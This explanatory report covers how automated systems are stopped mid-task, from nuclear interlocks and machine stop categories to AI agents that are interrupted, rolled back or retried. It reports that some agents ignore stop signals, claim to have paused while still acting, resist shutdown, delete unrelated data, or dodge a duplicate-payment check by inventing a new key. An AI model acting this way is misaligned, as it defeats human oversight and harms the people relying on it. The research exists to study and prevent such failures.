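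The agent with the wrong route had, in effect, carried out only part of the correction. It had the new goal, but the web page was still set up for the old one. Engineers at Knight Capital similarly rolled back the code but left the flag in customers' orders. This kind of error gives a wrong answer on a map, but on a shopping site it could send a parcel to the old address.

Claude Sonnet also took about 22 more actions on average in the four cases where an added detail made it fail a task it had otherwise completed. When an agent handled the message successfully, it usually needed about as many actions as before, which suggests that it kept its earlier work instead of starting again.

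Zou and colleagues also tested up to three interruptions in one task. Claude Opus completed 21 per cent of tasks after one message, 36 per cent after two and 42 per cent after three, because each message brought it closer to the full request. DeepSeek's rate fell slightly between the second and third messages, which they attribute to later messages interfering with earlier ones. But the fall amounts to one task out of 165, which is too small to support that explanation.

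The effect of timing would be the most relevant result here. Zou and colleagues moved the message to points between 20 and 80 per cent of the way through, and concluded that large models do best with late interruptions while smaller ones get worse. However, their table gives identical results for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek on all five websites at three of the four points, and for Qwen3 and Mistral at the last point. This looks like a copying error, and the repeated figures fit DeepSeek's results elsewhere in the paper better than Haiku's.

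Without the doubtful rows, there is little pattern. Claude Opus's figure rose from 47 per cent with the earliest message to 57 per cent with the latest, while the figure for Claude Sonnet, also a large model, fell from 47 to 42 per cent. The study therefore leaves open whether a late change of instructions does more damage than an early one.

### Queued actions that run after a stop signal

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested actual stop signals in June 2026. Their 1,072 scenarios cover 16 kinds of unsafe behaviour by agents, including "interruption failure", in which an agent carries on after someone tells it to stop. The tests use simulated tools and no real machines.

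In a typical scenario, an agent runs a warehouse, a laboratory, an irrigation system or a medicine dispenser. A supervisor tells it to stop or pause while another action is waiting in the queue. A second AI model, playing a user, then pushes the agent to continue, for example by pointing out that the job is nearly done or asking it to clear the queue before pausing.

The agent passes if it pauses, holds or cancels the queued actions, saves its place, and waits for permission to resume. It fails if it runs a queued action, reports the job as complete, restarts without permission, or says it has paused but keeps using its tools. The last failure would be particularly dangerous because the supervisor would believe the agent had stopped.

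Jia and colleagues ran 134 such tests on each of 12 models and had other AI models judge the results. One judge, Llama 4 Maverick, rated an average of 12.3 per cent of each model's runs unsafe. Llama 3.3 70B failed 91 per cent of its tests and Doubao-Seed-1.6 about 25 per cent, while GLM-5.1 and two Claude models never failed. Without Llama 3.3, the average falls to about 5 per cent.

Most of these models therefore stop when told to, even under some pressure, and interruption failure was among the less common problems in the test. Jia and colleagues examined four runs in which an agent failed, and each failure came only after at least two turns. The tests ended after four turns, so they might miss agents that would fail later. In a separate set of 180 scenarios of all kinds, raising the limit from four turns to ten increased the share of unsafe runs from 43 to 49 per cent.

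Correcting an agent may be harder than stopping it, but the evidence depends heavily on which model judges the runs. In another group of scenarios, the agent has to change its plan after a person tells it that something is wrong. Llama 4 Maverick rated 85 per cent of those runs unsafe, which would fit the stale routes in the web study. The main judge, GPT-5.4, placed them among the scenario types with fewer failures. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.4 on 78 per cent of their ratings, and with one another on 80 per cent of the runs they both checked.

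The scoring also assumes that pausing is safe. This is reasonable when the queued action would send a robot into an aisle where someone is standing, but less clearly so when a medicine dispenser has released the first of two drugs meant to be taken together. An agent that went on to release the second drug would fail the test, even if taking only one were worse for the patient than taking both or neither. The test measures whether agents obey a stop signal. It would need to model how each stop affects the process to measure whether obeying was the better choice.

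### How often people interrupt agents

Interruptions are a normal part of working with an agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), the AI company Anthropic analysed how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. New users interrupted it in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.

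If turns were independent, a new user would have about a 40 per cent chance of interrupting at least once in ten turns, and an experienced user about 61 per cent. But interruptions probably cluster in sessions that are going badly, so more sessions would have none than these figures imply.

Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in more than 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. Approving every step works like an interlock, while letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong makes the user a monitor. Monitoring is much less tedious, but stops will more often come in the middle of a task.

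People often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, much as the simulated users did in the web study, so an interruption doesn't necessarily indicate danger. Anthropic's figures don't show what state the work was in afterwards. They do show that people very often stop agents partway through, which makes the lack of documented harm from such stops slightly reassuring, although a half-edited program on someone's own computer would rarely make the news.

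### What "no usable stop" means

Perez's study contains the largest count of stops to AI systems. According to its October 2026 version, no stop occurred in roughly 80 per cent of 1,213 incidents, although one was available in many of them. A Financial Express article about California's plans for an AI "kill switch" said that these incidents "had no usable stop", which wrongly suggests that nobody could have stopped the systems.

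The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. Perez took 1,400 of them and removed 187 in which AI had played only an incidental part. For each of the rest, he recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible:

| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
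| A stop was available but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority | 506 | 42% |
| A stop was possible, but the technology did not exist | 126 | 10% |

Only the last two rows, which total 52 per cent, describe systems without a usable stop in the ordinary sense. The 28 per cent in the second row are more like the operator who had the authority to shut down his plant but didn't.

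Perez defines an available stop broadly, as one that someone could have activated, whether by pressing a switch or by invoking a legal power. The definition doesn't set how quickly the stop has to work. A court order that takes a month may be fast enough for a program that wrongly demands repayments from thousands of people, but it is too slow for a robot that is about to hit a child.

Perez also defines a stop more broadly than an emergency stop. Of the 241 stops, only 32 were technical cut-offs that acted inside the system as it ran. In the other 209, a company withdrew a product, a service provider cut it off, or a regulator or court ordered it to end. For the Boeing 737 MAX, Perez counts the 2019 grounding of the fleet, which is very different from a crew using the cockpit cut-off switches within seconds or minutes.

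Perez's coding is hard to follow in places. His rule is that withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. He therefore does not count a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots in 2016, which came days after one of them ran into a small child. Yet he does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The risk of another accident does not explain the difference, because the mall's other robots might have caused further harm just as Uber's other cars might have.

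Two AI models, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently did the first round of coding. Their codes matched in 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez resolved the differences using rules he had set beforehand. He also rechecked 24 cases where the codes matched, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed five. The finding that 80 per cent of cases had no stop is therefore fairly reliable, and Perez says the figure would have risen to about 86 per cent if he had resolved the contested cases the other way. The split between unused and missing stops is much less certain.

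The number of missing legal powers is large partly because of how Perez coded the cases. He coded deepfakes and similar material on online platforms as legal gaps, although he also recorded that reliably screening such material in advance isn't technically feasible. Giving more weight to this technical limit would move many of these cases into the last row of the table.

The pattern for agents is almost the reverse. Perez uses "agent" for any system that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, including driverless cars and patrolling robots. In 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was possible but missing, the missing part was the technology. Fifteen of those 30 cases involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents, which is far too few to generalize from.

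Agents were also stopped more often, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent for systems that don't act on their own. Perez warns that his coders were least consistent in judging how autonomous a system was. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, but Perez found only two incidents out of 1,213 in which a system resisted being stopped.

The database has the same bias as accident reports, since it will seldom include an agent that someone stopped before anything was lost. Perez asked only what stopped each system and what could have, so a stop that made matters worse would count in the first row of the table along with the successful ones. To find such cases, someone would have to work out what would have happened in each of the 241 incidents if nobody had stopped the system.

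## How industrial interlocks treat unfinished actions

In American nuclear power stations, a protective action that has started must run to completion, whether a sensor or a person started it. The rule comes from IEEE 279, a 1971 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The rule keeps a brief or flickering signal from leaving a plant only partly shut down.

Suppose a valve takes 20 seconds to close, and the pressure that triggers it hovers around the limit. If the valve followed the signal, it might close for three seconds, open for two, and take a long time to shut or never shut. Engineers prevent this with a "seal-in", such as a relay that holds itself closed after the first signal. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) tells the agency's reviewers to look for seal-ins in a plant's logic diagrams.

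Reviewers also have to assume the worst about equipment that engineers haven't qualified for accident conditions. They assume it fails if its failure would hinder the safety system, and that it works if working would do harm. They then add one random failure, and the safety system must still do its job. A working pump that keeps running after everything around it has stopped can therefore count against a design.

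### Why separate switches are not enough

IEEE 279 also required a manual way to start each protective action with as little equipment as possible. In Regulatory Guide 1.62, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1973), which then regulated nuclear power, rejected the argument that operators could do this with the individual switches for each pump and valve.

The AEC objected that using individual switches leaves out much of what an automatic start does. The automation also starts supporting systems, moves valves to the correct position, carries out the steps in order and applies any interlocks. For example, an emergency pump may need a second pump to cool its bearings. An operator who starts only the first pump may have emergency cooling for a few minutes, until the bearings overheat.

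Even an operator who knows every step can miss one. If a shutdown takes 12 separate operations and the operator gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of a complete shutdown is only about 89 per cent.

The AEC therefore asked for manual controls that start the whole protective action, do everything the automatic start does, and carry it through to completion. Plants could keep the individual switches as well.

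The manual and automatic controls also had to share as little equipment as possible. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, the reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically on 22 and 25 February 1983 because both of its trip breakers stayed closed, and operators shut it down manually each time. The fault was in worn relays that received the automatic signal. A manual control that depended entirely on the same relays would probably have failed too.

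### IEEE 603 and the revised guide

IEEE later replaced its 1971 standard with IEEE 603, which has the completion rule in clause 5.2. Under a 1999 change to US regulations, new plants and designs generally must follow the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, while older plants may stay with the earlier standard. Travers (1999), in *Amendment to SECY-98-294*, describes the new standard as a major improvement but says the basic criteria for protection systems are unchanged.

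The NRC, the AEC's successor, revised Regulatory Guide 1.62 in June 2010. The revision moved manual controls from the system level to the division level. A division is an independent set of safety equipment, and a plant might have four that back one another up.

In the transcript of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee* (2009), the chairman, Charles Brown, gives a reason for the change, noting that if one switch started all four divisions, a fault in that switch could block the whole manual shutdown. With a switch for each division, the operator has more to do, but one broken switch disables only a quarter of the equipment.

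Suppose each switch fails once in 1,000 uses. A plant with a single master switch would fail to shut down that often. If the plant instead had four switches, one per division, and any two divisions could shut it down, at least three switches would have to fail together. That would happen about once in 250 million uses if the failures were independent. This estimate is far too optimistic for human error, because an operator who forgets one switch may well forget the others.

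Having several switches is consistent with the 1973 guide because each one starts a complete sequence in its own division. If the operator misses a switch, that division stays idle while the others complete their sequences, which is much better than having all four divisions stop partway through.

Revision 1 is still the latest version on the NRC's list of guides. *Results of Periodic Review of Regulatory Guides (RG) 1.47 and RG 1.62* (Boyce, 2016) concluded that the agency should revise it within a year, but the list shows a 2017 review that left unspecified issues for future consideration.

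### When a protective action is complete

The completion rule does not define when an action is complete. An emergency pump that refills a vessel, for example, has to stop before it overfills the vessel and creates a new hazard.

IEEE 603 required a deliberate operator action to return the system to normal. When engineers voted on the 1980 edition, some asked whether this ruled out equipment that stops automatically. Heil (1986) reports in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* that the committee changed the text to distinguish returning the system to normal from controlling a protective action. Control includes ending the action and may have to be automatic.

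During an emergency, a pump might stop when the vessel is full and start again when the level drops. This is control, because the system is still responding to the emergency. Returning the system to normal would end that response, and only an operator should do that. The seal-in therefore has to keep the system in emergency mode even while individual pumps start and stop.

### False trips

The obvious objection to the completion rule is that the trip may be false. A faulty sensor can start an unnecessary shutdown, and finishing it costs money and stresses the equipment. When the NRC searched a database of more than 35,000 event reports from US plants, it found 198 events in which pumps or valves had operated spuriously when power failed and came back. This figure covers only one cause of false starts, and it doesn't show what share of all starts were false because the search didn't count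 the genuine ones.

The NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft of the revised guide, makes exceptions for interlocks that interrupt a protective action and for operators who deliberately step in when a procedure says so, for example after verifying that the trip was false. The draft also calls for manual controls for individual components, so that an operator can start a pump or move a valve that the main sequence has missed, or correct one that has moved by mistake.

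Confirming that a trip was false takes time, so the exception for operators is of little use in a shutdown that takes a few seconds. It matters more for emergency cooling, which can run for hours.

Suppose that completing a false trip costs $1 million and that cancelling a real one causes a $10 billion accident. The operator should then cancel only if the chance that the trip is real is below about one in 10,000. A strong hunch falls far short of that certainty, and so does a single reading like the one that misled the operators at Three Mile Island. Requiring a second, independent measurement before anyone cancels would protect against that kind of mistake.

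Some plants build limits on operator intervention into the controls. *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013) describes a visit to a Swedish nuclear plant where the system that isolates the reactor by closing valves is almost fully automatic. Operators can intervene only if the sensor readings meet certain conditions, so the override is itself interlocked. Lackman and Söderlund say that after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the industry tended to reduce operators' ability to stop automatic safety functions.

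Once the action is complete, the operator still has to reset the system before restarting the plant. *Resetting Protective Devices* advises that someone should understand and correct the cause first. After a false trip, this may mean replacing a sensor, which takes longer than pressing "cancel" but keeps the same sensor from tripping the plant again.

### Thirty minutes without operator action

Nuclear designers also try to make sure nobody has to intervene in a hurry. Lackman and Söderlund summarise international requirements under which automatic systems must handle foreseen emergencies on their own at first. This gives operators about 30 minutes to watch what the automation is doing without having to act. The aim is to keep them from jumping to conclusions and intervening wrongly.

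The NRC draft also uses 30 minutes. If a plant relies on a manual protective action, the operators should normally have that long to analyse the situation and respond, unless the designer can justify a different time. The American draft standard from the 1970s used 10 or 20 minutes.

The period requires the design to ensure that a manual action can still work after the operators have done nothing for half an hour. It doesn't forbid them to act sooner, so it would not have prevented the early mistake at Three Mile Island.

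For example, emergency cooling pumps first draw from a storage tank and later have to switch to water that has collected inside the reactor building. The NRC has its reviewers check whether operators have enough time to make this change by hand. Suppose the tank holds 1,200 cubic metres and the pumps use 1,800 an hour. The tank lasts 40 minutes, so if the changeover takes five minutes, operators have 35 minutes in which to start it. Larger pumps using 3,000 cubic metres an hour would empty the tank in 24 minutes, and the changeover should then be automatic.

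All this applies to emergencies that designers have foreseen. At Forsmark in Sweden in July 2006, a short circuit outside the plant damaged the power supply to its control systems. The reactor began to shut down automatically, but two of its four emergency diesel generators did not start, and operators could no longer see where the control rods were. After 22 minutes, they connected the two generators by hand. They could then check the rods, and the automatic shutdown sequence continued. Here the operators finished a protective action that the automation had left incomplete.

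The operators at Forsmark acted before the 30 minutes were up, though they probably had longer. Lackman and Söderlund cite an investigation which found that a meltdown would have been likely if all four power systems had failed and nobody had intervened within eight hours.

In 1989, a turbine fire at the Vandellòs nuclear plant in Spain melted the pipes that supplied compressed air to the valves. Workers could still turn the valves because each had a handwheel. The temperature came within 5 °C of the level at which the reactor could have lost all cooling.

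These two events show why it is risky to remove manual controls completely. Lackman and Söderlund chose them because operators had helped, so they don't show how often intervention helps. Operators may also become less able to use the controls after long periods with nothing to do. Lackman and Söderlund describe a simulator experiment with 20 engineering students. Automation lowered the students' mental workload, but they understood the situation best when they had to take part in decisions.

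### Stop categories for machines

In a factory, the choice is often about how to stop a machine and whether it should keep its power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop under power and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

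A category 0 stop doesn't depend on the controller, which may have caused the emergency, but it also removes any powered braking. Suppose a heavy drum coasts for 30 seconds after a power cut but stops in three if the motor brakes it. If someone's sleeve is caught, cutting the power leaves the drum turning for 27 seconds longer than braking would. Similarly, a crane that holds steel with an electromagnet drops its load when the power goes off, unless it has a backup supply.

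ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows category 0 or category 1, depending on the machine's risks. It doesn't allow category 2, because a machine that still has power can move again if its controller fails. The button has to latch. Resetting it must not restart the machine, which takes a separate decision, as in a nuclear plant.

Category 2 is still useful for ordinary pauses. For example, a robot arm can hold a part in place while a worker checks it, and a monitor cuts the power if the arm moves.

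### Robots that fall over

Walking robots are a difficult case for these categories. A robot on two legs stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so a category 0 stop can make it collapse. If its hips are 0.9 metres above the floor and its legs give way completely, the hips reach the floor in a little over 0.4 seconds. Someone standing next to it would hardly have time to move.

Suppose the robot is standing still beside a worker when a colleague across the room presses the emergency stop by mistake. The robot might injure the worker, whom it would not otherwise have touched. The stop is prompt and complete, but it doesn't produce a safe state.

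A category 1 stop is usually better, because the robot can crouch or sit before it loses power. This takes perhaps two seconds and needs a working controller, working joints and enough room. If the controller has failed, the robot may keep moving during those two seconds. A separate timer can limit the danger by cutting the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the robot has sat down. Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, offers both a stop that cuts motor power immediately and one that lets the robot settle first.

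Standards have been slow to cover industrial robots that have to balance actively. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, ISO's main safety standard for industrial robots, mainly deals with robot arms, which brakes can hold in place when the power goes off. That year, an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for balancing robots. Without a finished standard, each manufacturer has to make its own case that its robot stops safely, and customers will find it harder to compare robots.

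### A two-valve shutdown as a state machine

An industrial controller can apply these rules through a state machine, which lists the conditions a process can be in, the commands allowed in each, and the events that move the process from one condition to another. An example is the chemical reactor whose computer closed the cooling-water valve too early. The figures here are invented.

The reaction gives off heat while catalyst flows in and for about ten minutes after the flow stops. The controller therefore has to close the catalyst valve, keep the water flowing until the reactor is cool, and then close the water valve.

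Each valve has two position switches. The valve touches one when it is fully open and the other when it is fully closed. If it touches neither, it is partly open. If both switches signal contact, at least one is faulty, and the controller treats the valve as not closed.

| State | Position feedback | Time limit | Permitted commands | If a valve sticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Both valves open | None | Stop | Regular tests move each valve slightly to find a stuck one early |
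| Stopping | Catalyst valve closing or closed; water valve open until the reactor is cool, then closing | 6 s for the catalyst valve, 15 s for the water valve | Stop (no further effect); no cancel or start | Change to "partly stopped" when the limit expires |
| Partly stopped | At least one valve not confirmed closed within its limit | 5 s for a backup catalyst valve | Try the stuck valve again; close the backup valve; open the water valve | Close the backup valve, keep the water on until the reactor is cool, and call for repair |
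| Stopped | Both valves closed and the reactor cool | None | Reset, then start | If the water valve won't open, keep the catalyst valve closed |

Suppose catalyst flows at 2 litres a second through a fully open valve, and the flow falls in proportion as the valve closes. Closing normally takes four seconds, so about 4 litres enter the reactor during a normal stop. If the valve sticks when it is still 40 per cent open, the controller waits until the six-second limit and then closes the backup valve, which takes another four seconds. About 7.8 litres enter in total, nearly twice the normal amount, but the cooling water is still running and can carry away the extra heat.

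A controller without position switches would proceed as if the valve had closed. Catalyst would keep flowing at 0.8 litres a second, and after ten minutes, with 480 litres in the reactor, the controller would shut off the water. The partial stop could therefore be worse than not pressing "stop", which would have let in more catalyst but kept the cooling on.

If the water valve sticks instead, the reactor is already cool and has no catalyst flowing in, so the plant only wastes water until someone repairs the valve. Because the steps happen in this order, a stop that fails near the end leaves the plant in a state where it can safely remain.

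If the time limit for the catalyst valve is very short, the interlock will treat a slow valve as a stuck one, but each extra second lets another 0.8 litres through a valve stuck at 40 per cent. The limit can be fairly tight because closing the backup valve unnecessarily does little harm when the plant is stopping anyway. As in the Simplex architecture, the backup is useful only if it takes over early enough.

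Preventing the operator from cancelling a stop is harder to justify in the first few seconds, while the water is still running. If the trip was false, reopening the catalyst valve then would return the plant to normal without much danger. Once the water valve has begun to close, reopening the catalyst valve could start the reaction without enough cooling. A designer could allow cancelling until the water valve begins to close, but the operator would rarely have time to verify a false trip before the catalyst valve had closed, so it is simpler to finish the stop and restart.

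The position switches have limits too. A valve may touch its "closed" switch and still leak, and a switch attached to the motor would not detect a broken shaft between the motor and the valve. A flow meter in the catalyst pipe would be a good independent check, because it measures the flow that the shutdown is supposed to stop.

The designer also has to decide what each valve does if the plant loses power. One spring should close the catalyst valve, and another should open the water valve. Closing every valve would shut off the water and recreate the original problem.

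### A pause instead of a full stop

Even a well-designed shutdown may fail to help if people are reluctant to use it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people tend to avoid an emergency stop when it causes a costly interruption and a slow restart. They let the process continue and may look for a way around the problem. Herrmann proposes an option between a full shutdown and no action, in which a person temporarily changes what the automation does. The automation stays active in the background and then takes over again.

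One of Herrmann's examples is the emergency brake assistant in trucks. The assistant may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann suggests a button that suspends the assistant briefly. The assistant would then come back on automatically and signal that it is on again. If drivers press the button at every motorway entrance, the manufacturer should change the assistant's settings.

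A car that parks itself gives the driver more options. The driver might pause it while a group of children passes, steer by hand for a moment, or tell it to keep further away from a tree. Herrmann wants the controls to show when such an intervention begins and ends, and who is in charge at each moment. He also wants the person to be able to end it quickly and undo its effects if necessary.

People might act sooner if they have a cheaper option than a full stop. Suppose an operator sees a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would cost $500,000, an expected loss of $10,000. An operator who weighs only these costs will let the process run if the only alternative is a full stop that costs $20,000 in lost production, but will pause it if a pause costs $500 and prevents the accident just as well.

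The argument holds only if the pause is safe. A parking car can usually stop halfway into a space and wait. If the two-valve reactor froze halfway through its shutdown, catalyst might keep flowing through a half-closed valve. The reactor could pause safely with the catalyst valve fully closed and the water still running. The plant could wait in that state and restart more quickly than after a full shutdown. Designers would have to find a stable stopping point for each process, and some processes may not have one.

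Automatic resumption also conflicts with the rule that resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine. This isn't a problem for the truck, because it resumes a safety function. It would be dangerous for a metal press, which might start again while someone was reaching into it. Such a machine should stay paused until a person has checked that it is clear.

Herrmann's proposal is conceptual, and Herrmann gives no figures for the claim that costly restarts make people hesitate. Herrmann says no complete system of this kind exists yet, and that laboratory tests are difficult because the problems are rare and hard to reproduce. Restart costs are also only one reason to hesitate. The operator who let a runaway reaction continue because investigators had second-guessed earlier shutdowns might also have hesitated to press a pause button.

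## Stopping a software agent in the middle of a task

The controller in the two-valve reactor can read its position switches to determine how far a shutdown has progressed. An AI agent that works through other companies' services must often rely on their replies to determine whether its actions worked, and a reply can get lost. If someone stops the agent at that moment, nobody may know which of its actions took effect.

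Suppose an agent is paying 100 invoices of $1,000 each, in order, when someone stops it. The bank has confirmed 40 payments. The agent has sent the 41st request but received no reply, and it hasn't begun the other 59. Either the request never reached the bank, or the bank made the payment and the confirmation didn't reach the agent.

### Killing and restarting the agent

An immediate kill stops the program at whatever step it has reached. Suppose an agent is paying 100 invoices and is killed after it sends the 41st payment but before that payment is confirmed. The remaining 59 payments don't go out, but the kill can't recall the 41st. The company hasn't paid anyone twice at that point, but it could do so later, for example if an accountant counts 40 confirmations and pays the other 60 invoices by hand.

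A plain restart gives the agent the original task again. The agent then pays all 100 invoices, including the 40 it has already paid, and the company is short at least $40,000 until the suppliers return the money.

Suppose an agent is stopped partway through its 41st supplier payment. If it restarts from a record of completed actions, it skips the first 40. Whether it repeats the 41st depends on when the software records each payment. If the software records a payment only after the bank confirms it, the 41st is missing from the record and the agent sends it again. If the software records a payment before sending it, the agent skips the 41st, and the supplier may never receive the money.

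| What happens | 40 confirmed | 1 without a reply | 59 not begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate kill, no restart | Paid once | Unknown | Unpaid |
| Plain restart | Paid twice | Paid once or twice | Paid once |
| Restart from a record of confirmed payments | Paid once | Paid once or twice | Paid once |
| Restart from a record of sent payments | Paid once | Paid once or not at all | Paid once |

If nobody had stopped the agent, it would have paid the 40 once and gone on to the 59. The plain restart is therefore clearly worse than no intervention, and the damage comes from the restart rather than the stop. It is less clear whether the stop caused the doubt about the 41st invoice. It did if the bank's reply was on its way when the program ended, but if the reply was already lost, the agent would have faced the same doubt without the stop.

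Guessing whether the bank made the 41st payment can be expensive. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that it did, that recovering a duplicate costs $200 in staff time, and that the late fee for a missed invoice is $50. Sending the payment again has an expected cost of $140, and not sending it has an expected cost of $15. Sending it again is cheaper only if the chance that the bank already paid is below 20 per cent. Asking the bank is better than either, as long as the bank has a way to answer.

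### Keys that prevent a second payment

The usual protection against paying twice is an idempotency key, a unique label sent with each request. If the bank receives the same key twice, it returns the result of the first request instead of paying again. The agent can safely resend the 41st payment whether or not the first attempt got through.

This works only if both sides always use the key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) uses mathematical models of the messages to check the rules agents follow when paying for things. In one draft protocol, the server adds a charge to the running total before it sends its reply. If the reply gets lost and the agent retries without a stable key, the server can add the charge again. In another case, a web interface requires a key for changes to a checkout, but the version for AI tools leaves it optional. In the model, repeating a request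 without a key could repeat both the payment and the order. The proposed fix is to make the key mandatory and store it together with the result in a single step.

When a conventional program retries a payment, it runs the same code and sends the same idempotency key. An AI agent often writes new code for the retry, so it may send a different key.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied how agents recover when a program fails partway through. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, mail and payment apps in which agents work by writing short programs. Sometimes a program made a change, such as adding an item to a cart, and then crashed on a later line. The agent saw an error, rewrote the program and ran it again. In about 71 per cent of 1,897 such cases, the agent issued the completed changes a second time.

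Repeating a change isn't always harmful, so Trofimov and Novikov replayed a random sample of 200 cases and compared the apps' databases before and after. The databases confirmed a half-completed program in 145 of them, and the outcome was clear in 143. In 30 of those, the agent then did something harmful that the task did not allow:

- 20 repeated an effect, such as placing the same order again
- 6 made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product
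- 4 deleted data that had nothing to do with the task

None of the 30 agents had repaired the damage by the end of the run. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Trofimov and Novikov estimate that about 25 per cent of recoveries do harm, with a plausible range of 16 to 34 per cent.

These programs crashed by themselves, but a person who kills an agent halfway leaves the same kind of state behind. The figure doesn't transfer directly to invoices, because nearly all the confirmed cases involved the shopping app and many of the models were old. The study also doesn't compare these runs with runs that never crashed, and Trofimov and Novikov say that a wrong new order may just be a planning mistake. The duplicates are much harder to explain that way.

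A follow-up test used idempotency keys on 17 of the cases, with a small model, gpt-oss-20b, choosing the keys. Six of the 17 continuations did harm without keys, and five did harm with them. When the software also rejected every change that came without a key, seven did harm. These differences are too small to be meaningful with so few cases. The keys failed because the model tended to make up a new key for the same operation. When the software reported a conflict with completed work, the model got around it by choosing another key.

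Software could instead build the key from the content of the request. In 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases, this would have caught every harmful change. It would also have matched changes the task required in 30 cases, most of which had involved no harm. For example, an agent that empties a cart and starts again has to add the same product a second time.

The invoice agent would have the same problem if a supplier sent two genuine invoices for $1,000, because a key made from the supplier and the amount would block payment of the second. A key made from the supplier's name and the invoice number is better, because it differs between the two invoices and the agent has no reason to change it between attempts. The software that sends the payments should attach this key, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

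### Restoring the agent's memory

Many systems save an agent's state at intervals, usually the conversation and the agent's notes, so that it can return to an earlier point. Suppose the software saved the invoice agent's state after payment 20 and restores it after the stop. The agent has no memory of payments 21 to 40, so it makes them again, which costs $20,000, and then repeats the 41st.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting part of an agent's conversation does not undo a file change or a request sent to an outside service. A full rollback must also clear the system's internal records, because the abandoned steps may still be in the session history or the agent's long-term notes, and the agent can load them again from there. Traces can also remain on the server that runs the model.

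A survey of long-running agents, *Always-On Agents* (2026), adds that an agent tends to word its requests slightly differently after a restore, so outside services treat them as new. A restore can also bring back a permission the agent had already used up. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back, so there is little research on how rollback goes wrong.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that restores an agent's conversation and files together. The system saves both before each decision. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier point, and the system returns both to their state at that point. The agent also writes itself a short note on what went wrong, which the system keeps after the rewind.

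They tested it on 82 long engineering tasks with the model GPT-5.4. An agent that simply continued after a failed check is the baseline, and they also removed each part of the system in turn:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Rewind without restoring the agent's memory | 65.9% |
| Rewind without the note | 51.2% |
| Rewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |

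The last row is some of the best experimental evidence that a partial intervention with an AI agent can be worse than none. When the system restored the agent's memory but not the files, the agent had to work in an environment that didn't match what it remembered. It completed 36 of the 82 tasks, compared with 51 when it never rewound. However, the agent in this experiment chose to rewind rather than being stopped by a person, and Zhuang and colleagues built the set of tasks themselves.

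One example shows why the choice of restart point matters. An agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue image files, six of which had been damaged on purpose and had to stay that way. It repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files.

The agent that continued tried to damage the files again but couldn't reproduce the originals. The agent that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost the finished repairs and failed 26 times. AgentRewind returned to just before the catalogue step. This kept the repairs and restored the files, and it finished the task.

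Restarting can also be worse than carrying on. On another set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents that restarted completed 71 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for agents that continued, even though the restarted agents had notes from their earlier attempts. AgentRewind completed 83 per cent.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder. It can't undo a request to an outside service, so it would be risky for the invoice agent. If the agent ticks off each payment in a spreadsheet, a rewind to payment 20 would remove the 20 later ticks, but the suppliers would still have the money. The note might warn the agent about those payments, but a company shouldn't rely on it to prevent $20,000 in duplicate payments.

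A more cautious rule is to refuse such a rewind. *DART* (2026) describes a system that returns to the latest saved point from which the agent can restart without rewinding past an effect that the policy protects or undoing work that later steps depend on. If no saved point qualifies, it doesn't roll back. For the invoices, a sensible policy would forbid returning to any point before a confirmed payment.

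### Holding payments back

All these problems arise because the payments go out while the agent is still working. Two recent systems for AI agents use Gray's remedy of holding real actions back until the transaction commits.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles an action according to whether it can be undone. For example, an agent booking a holiday reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, because the providers allow cancellations, but the system holds back the confirmation email. If every step succeeds, the system sends the email. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations, as a saga would, and discards the unsent email.

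Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out, because the work behind them had failed, timed out or become outdated. They counted how many got through under each method:

| Method | Emails that got through |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 of 500 |
| Sagas (undo afterwards) | 400 of 500 |
| Restore a saved state and replay | 200 of 500 |
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
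| Atomix with emails wrongly classed as reversible | 300 of 500 |

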